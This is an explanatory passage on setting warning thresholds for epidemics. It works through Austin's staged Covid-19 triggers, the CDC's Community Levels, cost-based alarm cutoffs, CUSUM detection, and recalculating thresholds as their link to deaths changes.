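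Deaths are especially likely to fail as a trigger because they come late. *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland* (Abernethy and Glass, 2022) simulated lockdowns that started automatically when deaths or hospital patients reached a set number. A trigger based on daily deaths could keep hospital peaks down only if the threshold was very low. With a high threshold, the lockdown started too late or not at all. Starting the lockdown promptly after the trigger was more important when the trigger was the number of hospital patients. The timing of a lockdown affected the size of the peak more than its strength did.

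A designer who finds no usable threshold can try to change the hospital capacity, the delay or the doubling time. Extra hospital beds gain little time, but in the fastest case in the table, cutting the delay by a week raises the threshold from 3 to 12.5. Mild precautions already in force can help more. If they slow the doubling time from 3.5 days to seven, the threshold rises from 3 to 25. If none of these changes is possible, the organisation needs an earlier indicator, or it has to apply the safeguards without waiting for a reading.

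### Whether a lower threshold is always better

The formula gives the highest safe threshold, but some epidemic models suggest that setting it far lower can be a mistake. Evain and Loeb (2023), in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, studied restrictions that must eventually end, in a population that will never receive a vaccine. In their model, a strict early lockdown mostly postpones the epidemic, because hardly anyone is immune when the lockdown ends. They found that starting restrictions far below hospital capacity can make them longer and harsher without reducing the final number of infections. In one example, hospitals were full when 15% of the population was infected at once, and the shortest restrictions began at 13.6%, or about 91% of capacity.

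This result is consistent with the formula, because Evain and Loeb assume that the government can hold infections exactly at the chosen level as soon as they reach it. With D = 0, the formula gives θ = C, so a threshold close to capacity is safe. But a threshold at 91% of capacity leaves room for only 0.14 doublings. If infections doubled every week, hospitals would be full after one day, while real safeguards take weeks to reduce the number of patients.

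The Northern Ireland model does include delays of up to 20 days, and it supports part of the argument. In a version without imported infections, very low thresholds triggered repeated strong lockdowns for much of the first 1,000 days. Abernethy and Glass allowed no lockdowns after that, and the virus returned to a population with little immunity. A higher threshold led to fewer deaths in the long run, although keeping hospital peaks down still required earlier action. When they added a vaccination campaign, the lowest thresholds were again the best for repeated lockdowns. They warn that their model overestimates deaths, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

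How far below the formula's limit to set the trigger therefore depends on what the organisation gains from the extra time. An early trigger can prevent harm altogether if a vaccine, a repair or more capacity is on the way. If nothing will change during the delay, it may use up money and public patience the organisation will need later.

### How Austin set its thresholds

The simple formula did not fit Austin's problem because the limit was a number of intensive-care beds, the indicator was hospital admissions, and the growth rate changed whenever the city tightened or relaxed its measures. Yang and colleagues therefore simulated the epidemic and searched for the thresholds that worked best. Scientists, health officials, hospital executives and elected leaders had developed the system together in April and May 2020 for a metropolitan area of 2.2 million people. They agreed that hospitals must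 not be overwhelmed and that the strictest measures should last as short a time as possible.

Few American cities had a daily count of Covid-19 admissions in early 2020. According to UT Austin's *System Linked to Operational Hospitals, Shorter Lockdowns, Lives Saved*, Austin's three hospital systems supplied one, along with estimates of their capacity.

The simulated system had four stages, and the city moved between them according to the seven-day average of daily Covid-19 admissions. The researchers estimated the effect of each stage from Austin's hospital data up to 7 October 2020.

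| Stage | Average daily admissions | Example measures | Assumed cut in transmission | People infected by each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Masks and distancing recommended | 51% | 2.29 |
| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Mask mandate, some limits on bars and indoor dining | 60% | 1.87 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | Mask mandate, no indoor dining, no medium or large gatherings | 69% | 1.45 |
| Red | Above 120 | Order to shelter in place, no gatherings or travel | 78% | 1.02 |

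The last column assumes a population with no immunity, where the first three stages only slow the epidemic and even the red stage does little more than hold it level. Immunity from earlier infections makes each stage somewhat more effective.

The hospitals estimated that they could take 1,500 Covid-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. By August 2020 about 30% of Covid-19 patients in hospital were in intensive care. At that share, the 331 beds would fill once the hospitals held about 1,100 patients. The researchers therefore used intensive care capacity as the limit, and required a probability of at least 95% that the number of patients would stay within it for the whole year from 7 October 2020.

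Many sets of thresholds could meet this requirement, so the researchers chose the one with the lowest expected cost. They assigned a cost of 1 to a day in the blue stage, 10 to a day in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red. These figures are a judgement about how people value the restrictions. Under them, it is worth accepting up to nine extra days in orange to avoid one day in red, and a different ratio could have produced different thresholds. The simulated city also had to stay in each stage for at least two weeks.

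The search used 300 simulated epidemics, which differed in their parameters and in chance events, and produced the triggers of 10, 20 and 120. Thresholds that suit these 300 epidemics might do worse in others, so the researchers tested the triggers on 300 new ones. Intensive care overflowed in eight of them.

The red trigger could be as high as 120 because the orange stage had already slowed the epidemic by the time admissions reached that level. With only the yellow and red stages, the best red trigger fell to 90, and the median time in red rose from 14 to 65 days. An intermediate stage lengthens the doubling time, so the last threshold can be higher.

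### Five rules in the same simulation

Yang and colleagues ran the same 300 test epidemics under four other rules, including the French and Harvard rules from the first section, which they had not tuned to Austin.

| Rule | Red stage begins above | Chance of overflow | Median days in red | Median peak in intensive care | Peak in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised for intensive care | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 | 255 | 317 or more |
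| Two stages, optimised for intensive care | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 | 268 | 309 or more |
| Four stages, optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 | 275 | 412 or more |
| French | 60% of intensive-care beds | 38% | 39 | 312 | 426 or more |
| Harvard | 25 new cases per 100,000 a day | 0% | 42 | 122 | 157 or more |

The formula shows why intensive care overflowed so often under the French rule, which started the red stage at 199 patients. Reaching 331 patients from there takes a 1.7-fold increase, or 0.73 doublings, so the rule is safe only if the remaining delay is shorter than 0.73 doubling times. With the 15-day delay that *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures* found for critical cases, the number of patients would have to double no faster than about every 20 days for the rule to be safe.

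The closures under this rule were also long, partly because an epidemic usually grows faster before a lockdown than it shrinks during one. If infections double every seven days before the lockdown and halve every 21 days during it, each week of delay adds three weeks of lockdown. An indicator based on occupied beds also delays the end of the lockdown, because patients stay in intensive care for some time after new infections have fallen.

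An earlier trigger does not always shorten closures. The rule for all hospital beds set its red trigger so high that most simulated epidemics never reached it, though intensive care overflowed in a fifth of them. Under the Harvard rule, which triggered early, intensive care peaked at 122 patients in the median run, far below capacity, so the closures gave the simulated city more protection than it needed. A higher threshold on the same case counts might have shortened the closures at little risk.

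These comparisons are not entirely fair to the two outside rules. France's highest level also required more than 250 infections per 100,000 people in a week. The simulation omitted this condition, but including it could only have delayed the trigger further. Harvard's thresholds were criteria for reopening schools and businesses, and aimed to suppress the virus rather than to keep intensive care just within capacity. The column for days in red also makes the optimised rule look less restrictive than it was, because that rule kept the city in the orange stage for much of the winter. On 1 January 2021, 85% of its simulated epidemics were in orange and the other 15% in red.

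Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry reached a similar conclusion about late action in a real epidemic. *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025) reports the inquiry's findings that locking down one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave, and that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The number of deaths is a model's estimate, and the inquiry first presented it with too much confidence. *The Covid Inquiry's Modelling Problem*, a critical blog post from Trust the Evidence, recounts that the statistics regulator objected to the claim that modelling "has established" the figure. The modelled scenario also assumed that people would have voluntarily changed their behaviour a week earlier, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the lockdown.

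### The winter of 2020–21

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals lowered their estimate of intensive-care capacity for Covid-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. In the simple formula the threshold is proportional to capacity, C, so this change alone would lower a red trigger of 120 to about 73. Yang and colleagues reran their optimisation and concluded that the orange and red stages both had to begin earlier.

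The city feared that changing the rules would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions were rising to announce the change. On 19 November Mark Escott, the interim health authority for Austin and Travis County, announced that Stage 4 would now begin at 30 admissions a day and Stage 5 at 50, as Fox 7 Austin's *Travis County moves up to stage four COVID-19 risk guidelines* (2020) reported. These public triggers differ from the 20 and 120 in the published optimisation, which assumed 331 beds.

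The city lowered the orange trigger to a value that admissions had already passed, and moved to the orange stage the same day. The old trigger would not have required the move, since Community Impact's *Austin and Travis County move to Stage 4 coronavirus risk* (2020) gives it as 40 and average admissions at the time of the announcement as 32. Yang and colleagues write that the city left ample time to win public support before admissions reached the new triggers, which was true of the red stage, which began a month later, but hardly of the orange one.

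The average passed the red trigger on 21 December, reaching 50.1, according to the television station KHOU. Escott said the next day that his agency would watch the trend for a few days, but the city declared the red stage on 23 December, when the average was 54.4. The Austin Chronicle's *Amidst COVID-19 Surge, Austin-Travis County Moves to Stage 5 Restrictions* (2020) attributes the timing to concern about gatherings at Christmas and New Year. The number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January 2021, just below 200. The city returned to the orange stage on 9 February and to yellow on 13 March.

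### How strong a test the winter was

Yang and colleagues conclude that the red stage prevented an overwhelming surge, "but just barely". The peak came three weeks after the red stage began, which is about when one would expect it if the measures worked. But the same peak could have come from people becoming more careful as hospitals filled up, or from the end of the holidays, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Austin without the red stage.

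The measures were also weaker than those in the model. The simulated red stage was an order to shelter in place, while the real one consisted of guidelines. Community Impact's *Travis County moves to Stage 5 under COVID-19 risk guidelines* (2020) reports that people should avoid gatherings outside their household and go out to shops and restaurants only for essentials, and that businesses should switch to delivery or collection. Whether such advice reduces transmission by 78% depends on how many people follow it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if people comply less than the model assumes, their system may fail to protect hospitals, and if they comply more, restrictions will last longer than necessary.

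Austin's closure kept the city in the red stage for 48 days, much longer than the median of 14 days in the simulations, where 90% of runs fell between 0 and 16. The simulations assumed 331 beds and a trigger of 120, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the city's experience that winter does not suggest that two weeks of the strictest measures would be enough.

The wave also grew slowly. Community Impact reports that average admissions rose from 30 at the beginning of December to 54.4 on 23 December, which implies a doubling time of about 26 days. Even if admissions had kept growing at that rate for the 22 days between crossing the red trigger and the peak in intensive care, they would have risen only 1.8-fold. At the three-day doubling time that Europe saw in March 2020, they would have risen about 160-fold, so a trigger of 50 would have been useless.

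One successful winter is weak evidence about which rule is better. In the simulations, the optimised rule avoids an overflow about 97% of the time and the French rule 62% of the time, so a winter without an overflow is only about 1.6 times as likely under the optimised rule. Most of the evidence for Austin's thresholds comes from the simulations, which depend on the assumed effects of the stages.

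The designers also point to death rates. By 22 March 2021, Travis County had recorded 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, 120 in Houston's county and 143 in Dallas's. The Austin area also spent the fewest days of any Texas region under state-ordered limits on surgery and businesses that winter. But these raw comparisons reflect everything that distinguishes Austin, which may include age, income, working conditions and earlier infections. They are also not independent, because Escott and the city's mayor, Steve Adler, co-wrote the study.

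The October revision is the best-supported part of the Austin experience. Yang and colleagues checked their assumptions every week and found that the original triggers were still good enough in every case except the fall in capacity. On 23 December, intensive care was three weeks from its new limit, but average admissions were less than half the 120 at which the original optimisation would have started the red stage, so without the revision the published trigger would have been no help that day.

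Austin later also took the speed of growth into account. CultureMap Austin's *Austin officially moves back to Stage 5 risk level for COVID-19* reports that by August 2021 the city's threshold for Stage 5 was a range from 50 to 90 admissions a day, "depending on the rate of increase". The city also listed the doubling time of new cases among the indicators for moving to that stage. With a delay of 21 days, the formula would justify a range this wide if the doubling time varied between 14 and 32 days. In early August 2021, during what health officials called the fastest surge so far, the city moved to Stage 5 at an average of 67 admissions a day, well below the top of the range.

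## False alarms, missed alarms and thresholds that go out of date

Even a well-calculated threshold produces false alarms and misses, because no indicator follows a risk exactly. Lowering the threshold prevents some misses but causes more false alarms, so the designer has to decide how many more to accept for each miss prevented. A threshold goes out of date when the relation between the indicator and the harm changes. In American states, fixed thresholds for predicting high Covid-19 mortality were 83 to 87% accurate in 2021 but only 45 to 68% accurate in the first nine months of 2022.

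### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of dangerous periods in which the indicator crosses the threshold, and its specificity is the share of safe periods in which the indicator stays below it. How far to trust an alarm depends on both, and on the base rate, which is the share of all periods that are dangerous.

Suppose 200 hospitals each check an indicator weekly for 50 weeks, for a total of 10,000 checks. A dangerous surge follows 1% of them. The alarm has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

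| | Surge follows | No surge follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are true. The alarm goes off in 5% of safe weeks, but there are 99 times as many safe weeks as dangerous ones. An alarm is still informative, since it raises the probability of a surge from 1% to 15%, while a week without an alarm lowers it to 0.1%.

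When a harm is this rare, raising specificity helps much more than raising sensitivity. If the alarm caught every surge, 17% of alarms would be true. If it instead had a specificity of 99%, 48% would be true. The share also depends on the base rate. If surges followed 10% of checks, as might happen in winter, 67% of the original alarms would be true. At the original base rate, requiring a second, independent indicator with the same error rates to cross its threshold too would make 77% of alarms true, but more surges would be missed.

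### The cost-based cutoff

An alarm that is false 85% of the time can still be worth acting on if misses are expensive enough. Let p be the probability that harm will follow. An organisation that acts risks a false alarm, with probability 1 − p, and one that waits risks a miss, with probability p. If a miss costs w times as much as a false alarm, acting has the lower expected cost when

p · w > 1 − p

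which is the same as

p > 1 / (1 + w)

In the hospital example p is 15%, so acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* (Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield, 2023) applies the same rule to Covid-19 alerts, with three values of w.

| Attitude | w | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't cry wolf" | 0.5 | 2/3 |
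| Neutral | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Better safe than sorry" | 2 | 1/3 |

The cost of a miss in this formula is smaller than the harm itself. A safeguard usually prevents only part of a harm, and the organisation has to pay for it, so a miss costs the preventable part minus the price of the safeguard. Bilinski and colleagues' weight is

w = (αD − S₁) / S₀

where D is the cost of the disease, α is the share of it that the intervention prevents, S₁ is the cost of intervening when the danger is real, and S₀ is the cost of intervening needlessly. Suppose D is 100 and both intervention costs are 10. If the intervention prevents 60% of the disease, w is 5 and the cutoff is about 17%. If it starts late and prevents only 20%, w falls to 1 and the cutoff rises to 50%. Delay therefore weakens the case for acting on a doubtful alarm. If the safeguard would prevent less than it costs, w is negative and the organisation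 should not use it at any probability.

Weather forecasting has a simpler version of the rule, the cost-loss ratio. A council can pay C to grit its roads, or it can risk losing L if they freeze. If the chance of ice is p, leaving the roads untreated costs p · L on average, so the council should grit when p exceeds C/L. If gritting costs £20,000 and ice would cost £100,000, it should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. The two rules agree because needless gritting costs C and a miss costs L − C more than gritting would have, so w = (L − C)/C and 1/(1 + w) = C/L. The simpler version assumes that the protection prevents the whole loss.

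Each safeguard has its own cutoff, even if several depend on the same indicator, because some are more burdensome than others. Closing businesses requires a fairly high probability of harm, while preparations that impose little burden can begin at a low probability. Officials will disagree about w, since nobody can assign an exact value to a closed school or a death. Bilinski and colleagues object that existing methods leave such preferences unstated. Once officials state a value for w, critics can at least check whether the threshold follows from it.

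The rule is less useful for catastrophes. If w is 1,000, the cutoff is 0.1%, and few models can reliably distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%.

### What noise reduction costs in time

Designers can smooth the indicator to reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. If daily counts vary independently around a steady level, their average over n days varies only 1/√n as much. But that average reflects the middle of its window, (n − 1)/2 days before the latest figure, so a seven-day average lags by about three days.

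| Window | Random variation left | Delay when growth is steady | Latest value as a multiple of the average, if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | none | 1 |
| 7 days | 38% | 3 days | 1.3 |
| 14 days | 27% | 6.5 days | 1.8 |
| 28 days | 19% | 13.5 days | 2.8 |

The first week of smoothing is the most worthwhile because it removes most of the noise. Going from 14 days to 28 removes little more noise and delays the alarm by another week. If the indicator doubles weekly, the designer would have to divide the threshold by 2.8 to compensate for a 28-day window, which would bring back some of the false alarms.

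Some systems require the indicator to stay above its threshold for several periods, which has the same drawback. *Mortality surveillance as an early warning system for respiratory infection outbreaks*, a study of Alexandria in Egypt, counted excess deaths from respiratory failure as a signal only if they persisted for at least three consecutive months. If chance alone produced an excess in 10% of months, and each month were independent, it would produce three in a row only 0.1% of the time. The rule is reasonable for the researchers' purpose, which was a screening tool that local staff could apply with simple methods. It would be far too slow as a trigger for restrictions, since even an outbreak that doubles only once a month grows eightfold in three months.

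### Detecting small rises with CUSUM

A small but lasting rise can go unnoticed for a long time if every day's figure looks normal by itself. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, detects such rises by adding up the amounts by which an indicator exceeds its normal level. It has four steps:

1. Determine the normal level and the smallest rise worth detecting. Suppose a hospital normally admits ten patients a day, and its managers want to notice a rise to 13.
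2. Set a reference value halfway between the two, here 11.5.
3. Each day, subtract the reference value from the number of admissions and add the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, set it to zero, so that a quiet month cannot offset a later rise.
4. Raise the alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, here 12.

If x(t) is the number of admissions on day t, the running sum is

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − 11.5)

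| Day | Admissions | Minus reference value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 15 | +3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 12 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 16 | +4.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 14 | +2.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no day had more than 16 admissions. At the normal level, about 5% of days have 16 or more by chance, so a manager looking at single days would have had little reason to react.

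Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The next table shows this trade-off for detecting a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of typical day-to-day random variation. The limit is also in standard deviations. The figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed data.

| Limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect the rise |
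|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 120 days | 6 days |
| 4 | about 340 days | 8 days |
| 5 | about 940 days | 10 days |

Each step up in the limit delays detection by two days and nearly triples the time between false alarms. A plain threshold on daily figures, set to give one false alarm in 340 days, would take about 25 days to detect the same rise. CUSUM's advantage disappears for large, sudden changes. If the indicator jumps by three standard deviations, both methods detect it in about two days.

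The method would have suited BP's Texas City refinery, where losses of containment rose from about eight a week in 2002 to twelve in 2004. If the rate had risen that much at once, a weekly CUSUM with a limit of 3 would have detected the increase in about five weeks and would have raised a false alarm every few years.

However, CUSUM depends on a correct normal level. If admissions rise every winter, or if hospitals start to report more completely, the sum grows even though nothing is wrong. A detected change may also be harmless, since a hospital whose admissions rise from 10 to 13 may have room for many more. CUSUM can show that a process has changed, but the designer still needs to know how the new level relates to the harm.

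### The CDC's Covid-19 Community Levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) faced that problem with Covid-19. Since September 2020 it had rated the spread of the virus in each area by new cases and the share of positive tests. By early 2022 most Americans had some immunity, and the same number of infections led to fewer severe illnesses than before. In February 2022 the agency introduced Community Levels, which rated every county low, medium or high. At the high level, it recommended that everyone wear masks indoors in public.

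The number of new cases determined which thresholds applied to the two hospital indicators, and the worse of those indicators determined the level.

| New cases per 100,000 in a week | Hospital indicator | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 | New Covid-19 admissions per 100,000 in a week | Below 10 | 10 to 19.9 | 20 or more |
| Fewer than 200 | Staffed inpatient beds with Covid-19 patients | Below 10% | 10 to 14.9% | 15% or more |
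| 200 or more | New Covid-19 admissions per 100,000 in a week | – | Below 10 | 10 or more |
| 200 or more | Staffed inpatient beds with Covid-19 patients | – | Below 10% | 10% or more |

For example, in the data that accompany CDC's *COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), the neighbouring Alabama counties of Baldwin and Mobile both had 11.3 weekly admissions per 100,000, a figure the agency calculated for whole hospital service areas. Baldwin had 91 new cases per 100,000 and was at the medium level, while Mobile had 244 and was at the high level.

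CDC wanted its COVID-19 Community Levels to predict severe disease and strain on hospitals early enough for people to respond. Its *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022) explains that analysts compared lags of one to six weeks and found the strongest correlations with outcomes three weeks later. They rejected deaths as an indicator because deaths lag and small counties have too few of them. Intensive-care occupancy had similar problems. The agency's launch slides, *Scientific Rationale summary COVID 19 Community Levels* (2022), also list percentage-change measures among the rejected indicators. The analysts thought the public would find these hard to interpret, so the levels did not directly account for how fast an outbreak was growing.

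The analysts chose the thresholds by comparing several combinations on data from March 2021 to January 2022. They scored each combination by AUROC, the probability that a county at a higher level has a worse outcome three weeks later than a county at a lower level. Random ranking would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The chosen thresholds scored 0.86 for occupied inpatient beds but only about 0.7 for deaths.

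The other combinations did almost as well, with average scores between 0.79 and 0.81, although some set the high level at 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 and others at 30. The agency therefore had little reason to prefer one threshold to another based on predictive performance. AUROC measures how well an indicator ranks counties but does not account for the consequences of a miss or a false alarm. Bilinski and colleagues point out that the agency did not base its thresholds on any particular death rate, so officials in a county at the high level could not tell how many deaths to expect.

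### What followed a "high" rating

Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski, two health-policy researchers, calculated that number in 2022. They treated the high level as an imperfect diagnostic test for high mortality and looked at deaths three weeks after an area entered that level. Xiang's *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy* reports their result as an average of 2.6 deaths per 100,000 people a week, with a median of 2.4. In a country of 330 million, that average would mean about 1,200 deaths a day.

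Bilinski and colleagues set their own limit for high mortality at one death per 100,000 a week, based on peak mortality from influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus, in a severe season. The typical area entering the high level was heading for more than twice that rate.

Salomon and Bilinski also tested alternatives with lower thresholds for cases or admissions. These had higher sensitivity than the CDC's version, and areas they did not flag were more likely to escape high mortality. The CDC's version had higher specificity, and its alarms were more often correct. Neither is better at every value of w. The main safeguard at the high level was advice to wear masks, which is a small burden compared with a lockdown. False alarms therefore do little harm, which raises w and favors a lower threshold. But if few people follow the advice, it prevents few deaths, which lowers w. The CDC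 published no estimate of the harm from false alarms or the deaths prevented with its thresholds, so it is hard to judge whether it chose well.

### How fixed thresholds went out of date

A year later, Bilinski and colleagues tested how long such thresholds stay accurate. They used the CDC's three indicators to predict whether a state or county's weekly deaths would exceed one per 100,000 three weeks later. For each of five sets of indicators, they tried a grid of thresholds and kept those that worked best between April and December 2021, when the Delta variant caused a large wave. They then applied those thresholds to the Omicron period, January through September 2022. Accuracy here is the share of correct predictions, weighting states by population and counting false alarms and missed alarms equally.

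| Rule for predicting high mortality in states | Accuracy, April–December 2021 | Accuracy, January–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict high mortality | 68% | 41% |
| Never predict high mortality | 32% | 59% |
| Fixed thresholds, fitted to 2021 | 83–87% | 45–68% |
| CDC Community Levels | 64% | 71% |
| Predict that the current state of mortality will continue | 80% | about 80% |
| Thresholds refitted to recent data | 86–89% | 77–83% |

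The first two rows follow from how common high mortality was. In 2022 most of the fixed thresholds did worse than a rule that never raised the alarm. They had performed similarly to one another in 2021, so nobody could have known in advance which set would hold up best. The drop was smaller in counties, from 73–75% to 54–70%. The CDC's own levels did poorly in 2021 and better in 2022, probably because their higher thresholds missed much of the mortality in the Delta wave and gave fewer false alarms under Omicron. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the CDC also designed them to predict strain on hospitals.

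The simplest of the fixed rules, an alarm at five weekly admissions per 100,000, was right more than 90% of the time in three quarters of the study period and less than half the time in the spring and summer of 2022. A fall in deaths per admission explains much of the change. *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) estimates about 17 deaths for every 100 admissions up to March 2022 and seven from April onwards, and attributes the drop to immunity, better treatment and changes in the virus. At these ratios, a state should expect high mortality, meaning one death per 100,000, at about six admissions per 100,000 before April 2022, close to the fitted threshold of five, and at about 14 afterwards. A state with ten admissions per 100,000 would therefore have triggered the alarm in both periods, but should have expected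 high mortality only in the first.

Changes in measurement can have the same effect. As people tested themselves at home, laboratory tests became rarer, so a larger share of them were positive. In one of the two data sources that Scobie and colleagues compared, when 10% of tests were positive, there were about 20 weekly admissions per 100,000 before April 2022 and about seven afterwards. A fixed threshold on the share of positive tests would have gone out of date even if the virus had stayed just as dangerous.

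### How refitting works

Bilinski and colleagues' alternative recalculates the threshold from recent data. Every week, an analyst does the following:

1. Take the last four weeks of deaths in all states and pair each week with the indicators from three weeks earlier. With 50 states, this gives about 200 observations, although any one state contributes only four.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns the indicators into a probability of high mortality.
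3. Put this week's indicators into the formula to obtain the probability of high mortality three weeks from now.
4. Rate a state as high risk if its probability exceeds 1/(1 + w).

If X is the number of admissions per 100,000 and the only indicator, the formula in the second step is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X

where the data determine β₀ and β₁. At the cutoff, p/(1 − p) equals 1/w, so the threshold on admissions is

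θ = (−ln w − β₀) / β₁

Suppose the regression gives β₀ = −6 and β₁ = 1. A neutral decision-maker, with w = 1, then acts at six admissions, and one who considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm acts at 5.3. If admissions become less deadly and the next fit gives β₀ = −7 and β₁ = 0.5, the two thresholds rise to 14 and 12.6, even though the mortality limit and each decision-maker's w stay the same.

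Refitted thresholds scored 77 to 83% in the states in 2022, and they also beat fixed ones for other values of w and for predicting intensive-care admissions. They still beat the Community Levels when the researchers let the fixed rules train on early Omicron data. In 2022 they were about as accurate as the rule that current mortality will continue, but in the sharper waves of 2021 they were six to nine percentage points better. They were also seldom far behind the best method in any quarter, which matters because a designer cannot know what the next quarter will be like.

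The best versions needed only hospital admissions and current mortality. The CDC found something similar when it compared the Community Levels with a simpler rating based on admissions alone. According to Scobie and colleagues, the two gave the same level more than 99% of the time. This may be because a county would normally cross the admissions threshold of ten per 100,000 a week long before the one for beds. By their ratios, Covid-19 patients filled 10% of beds when weekly admissions reached about 25 per 100,000. The agency switched to admissions alone in May 2023.

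### When refitting fails

Refitting the threshold also involves a delay. If a new variant changes how many admissions end in death, the first altered outcomes arrive three weeks later, and all four weeks of training data reflect the change only after six weeks. Until then, the threshold is partly or wholly the old one. This produces false alarms, which are tolerable, if the disease has become milder, but missed alarms if it has become deadlier. Bilinski and colleagues therefore accept that officials may need to act on an unusually lethal variant before the data show any change in the relation between admissions and deaths.

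The researchers also tested the method on simulated epidemics. Refitting did not help when the relation between indicator and outcome was constant, and the method did worse than a fixed threshold when waves were extremely sharp, because areas passed from low to high so quickly that there were too few observations near the threshold to locate it. A wrong threshold also does the most damage during fast growth, so a designer who expects such growth has reason to keep a fixed, cautious threshold as a backstop. Changes in how often hospitals report can require manual correction, and many counties now publish deaths less often, which leaves the method with less of the outcome data it needs.

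Safeguards that work can also push the threshold too high. Suppose admissions cross the threshold, the city closes restaurants, and few people die. The next regression then links that number of admissions to low mortality, and the threshold rises, even though the restrictions kept mortality low. The effect was probably small in 2022, when the high level mostly triggered advice. With strict safeguards it could be large, and the designer would have to estimate how many deaths would have occurred without them.

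### A fire alarm, not a forecast

Bilinski and colleagues warn against reading their ratings as leading indicators of surges. They call such metrics a "fire alarm" that goes off once a surge has begun. The ratings predict deaths three weeks ahead because most of the people who will die by then already have the virus, and many are already in hospital. They cannot predict whether infections will start to rise next month, which depends on the season and on new variants.

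High accuracy can hide this weakness. Over the 39-week test period in 2022, a rule that missed the first three weeks of a surge and was right in every other week would score 92%, even though a warning is most useful in those three weeks. Predicting that current mortality will continue leads to this error, because the prediction is high only after mortality is already high. Bilinski and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the start of a surge when evaluating metrics. A designer could also report how many days before each surge the alarm came, along with its accuracy.

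A fire alarm is still useful because it can prompt measures that reduce deaths from the fourth week on. Officials who need to act before a surge have to use earlier, less certain evidence.

### Does a moving threshold move the goalposts?

One objection to recalculating thresholds is that an organisation sets them in advance to prevent argument when the indicator gets close. A threshold offers no protection if officials can raise it whenever it is about to apply, and people who accepted last month's rule may feel cheated by a new one. A rule that changes every week is also hard to remember. *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues) found that the CDC's weekly ratings could be unstable even with fixed thresholds.

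But keeping the threshold fixed also changes the standard, because the amount of harm it stands for changes. Ten weekly admissions per 100,000 meant about 1.7 deaths until March 2022 and about 0.7 afterwards. When the CDC switched to admissions alone in 2023, it kept its old thresholds of ten and 20, which Scobie and colleagues say ensured continuity. That may have been a sensible choice for an agency that also cared about crowded hospitals. But because the CDC had never tied the thresholds to a death rate, the public had no standard for judging whether they were out of date.

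The objection is therefore strongest when officials change a threshold without having said what it was for. A designer can answer much of it by keeping the tolerated level of harm and w fixed, and publishing the formula that turns them into a threshold. Anyone with the data can then check each revision. Bilinski and colleagues regard transparency as the key to answering the objection, and have published their data and code.

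It also helps to revise thresholds on a fixed schedule. A version of the method that refitted its threshold quarterly was slightly less accurate than the weekly one, but people could rely on the same number for three months. A schedule also prevents officials from choosing a convenient moment to make changes, whereas Austin announced its lower triggers in November 2020 only after admissions had passed one of them. Covid Act Now, an American data tracker, marked a change well. When it revised its scoring in April 2022 to reflect vaccination and natural immunity, it drew a dotted line at the date on its charts and left earlier admissions ungraded, so that readers would not judge past weeks by the new standard.

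A published formula still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the tolerated death rate and w. But an official who wants to loosen the rule for political reasons has to change one of them openly, and can't easily present the change as a technical correction.

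## How many levels to have, and when to step down

Most organisations put one or more intermediate levels between normal operation and their strictest safeguards. These levels let them respond early with moderate measures, but each one adds a threshold that people have to remember and the indicator can cross back and forth. The designer also has to decide when to step down. Epidemic planners usually have reason to tighten quickly and relax slowly. Bank regulators do the opposite, giving up to a year's notice before they raise requirements but cutting them overnight.

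### What an extra level buys

As the Austin simulations showed, a mild level slows the growth of a risk, so the organisation needs its strictest level later or not at all. But an intermediate level helps only if the indicator stays in it long enough for its safeguards to work. Suppose a city wants to see the effect of each level before moving to the next. With a total delay D and a doubling time T, neighbouring thresholds must then be at least a factor of 2^(D/T) apart, and the highest must be at least that factor below the limit C. If m is the smallest usable threshold, the number of thresholds n that fit is

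n ≤ (T/D) · log₂(C/m)

With a limit of 200 hospital admissions a day, a smallest usable threshold of ten and a delay of 21 days, the result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Thresholds that fit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 5 | 10, 17, 28, 48, 80 |
| 14 days | 2 | 10, 28 |
| 7 days | 1 | 10 |
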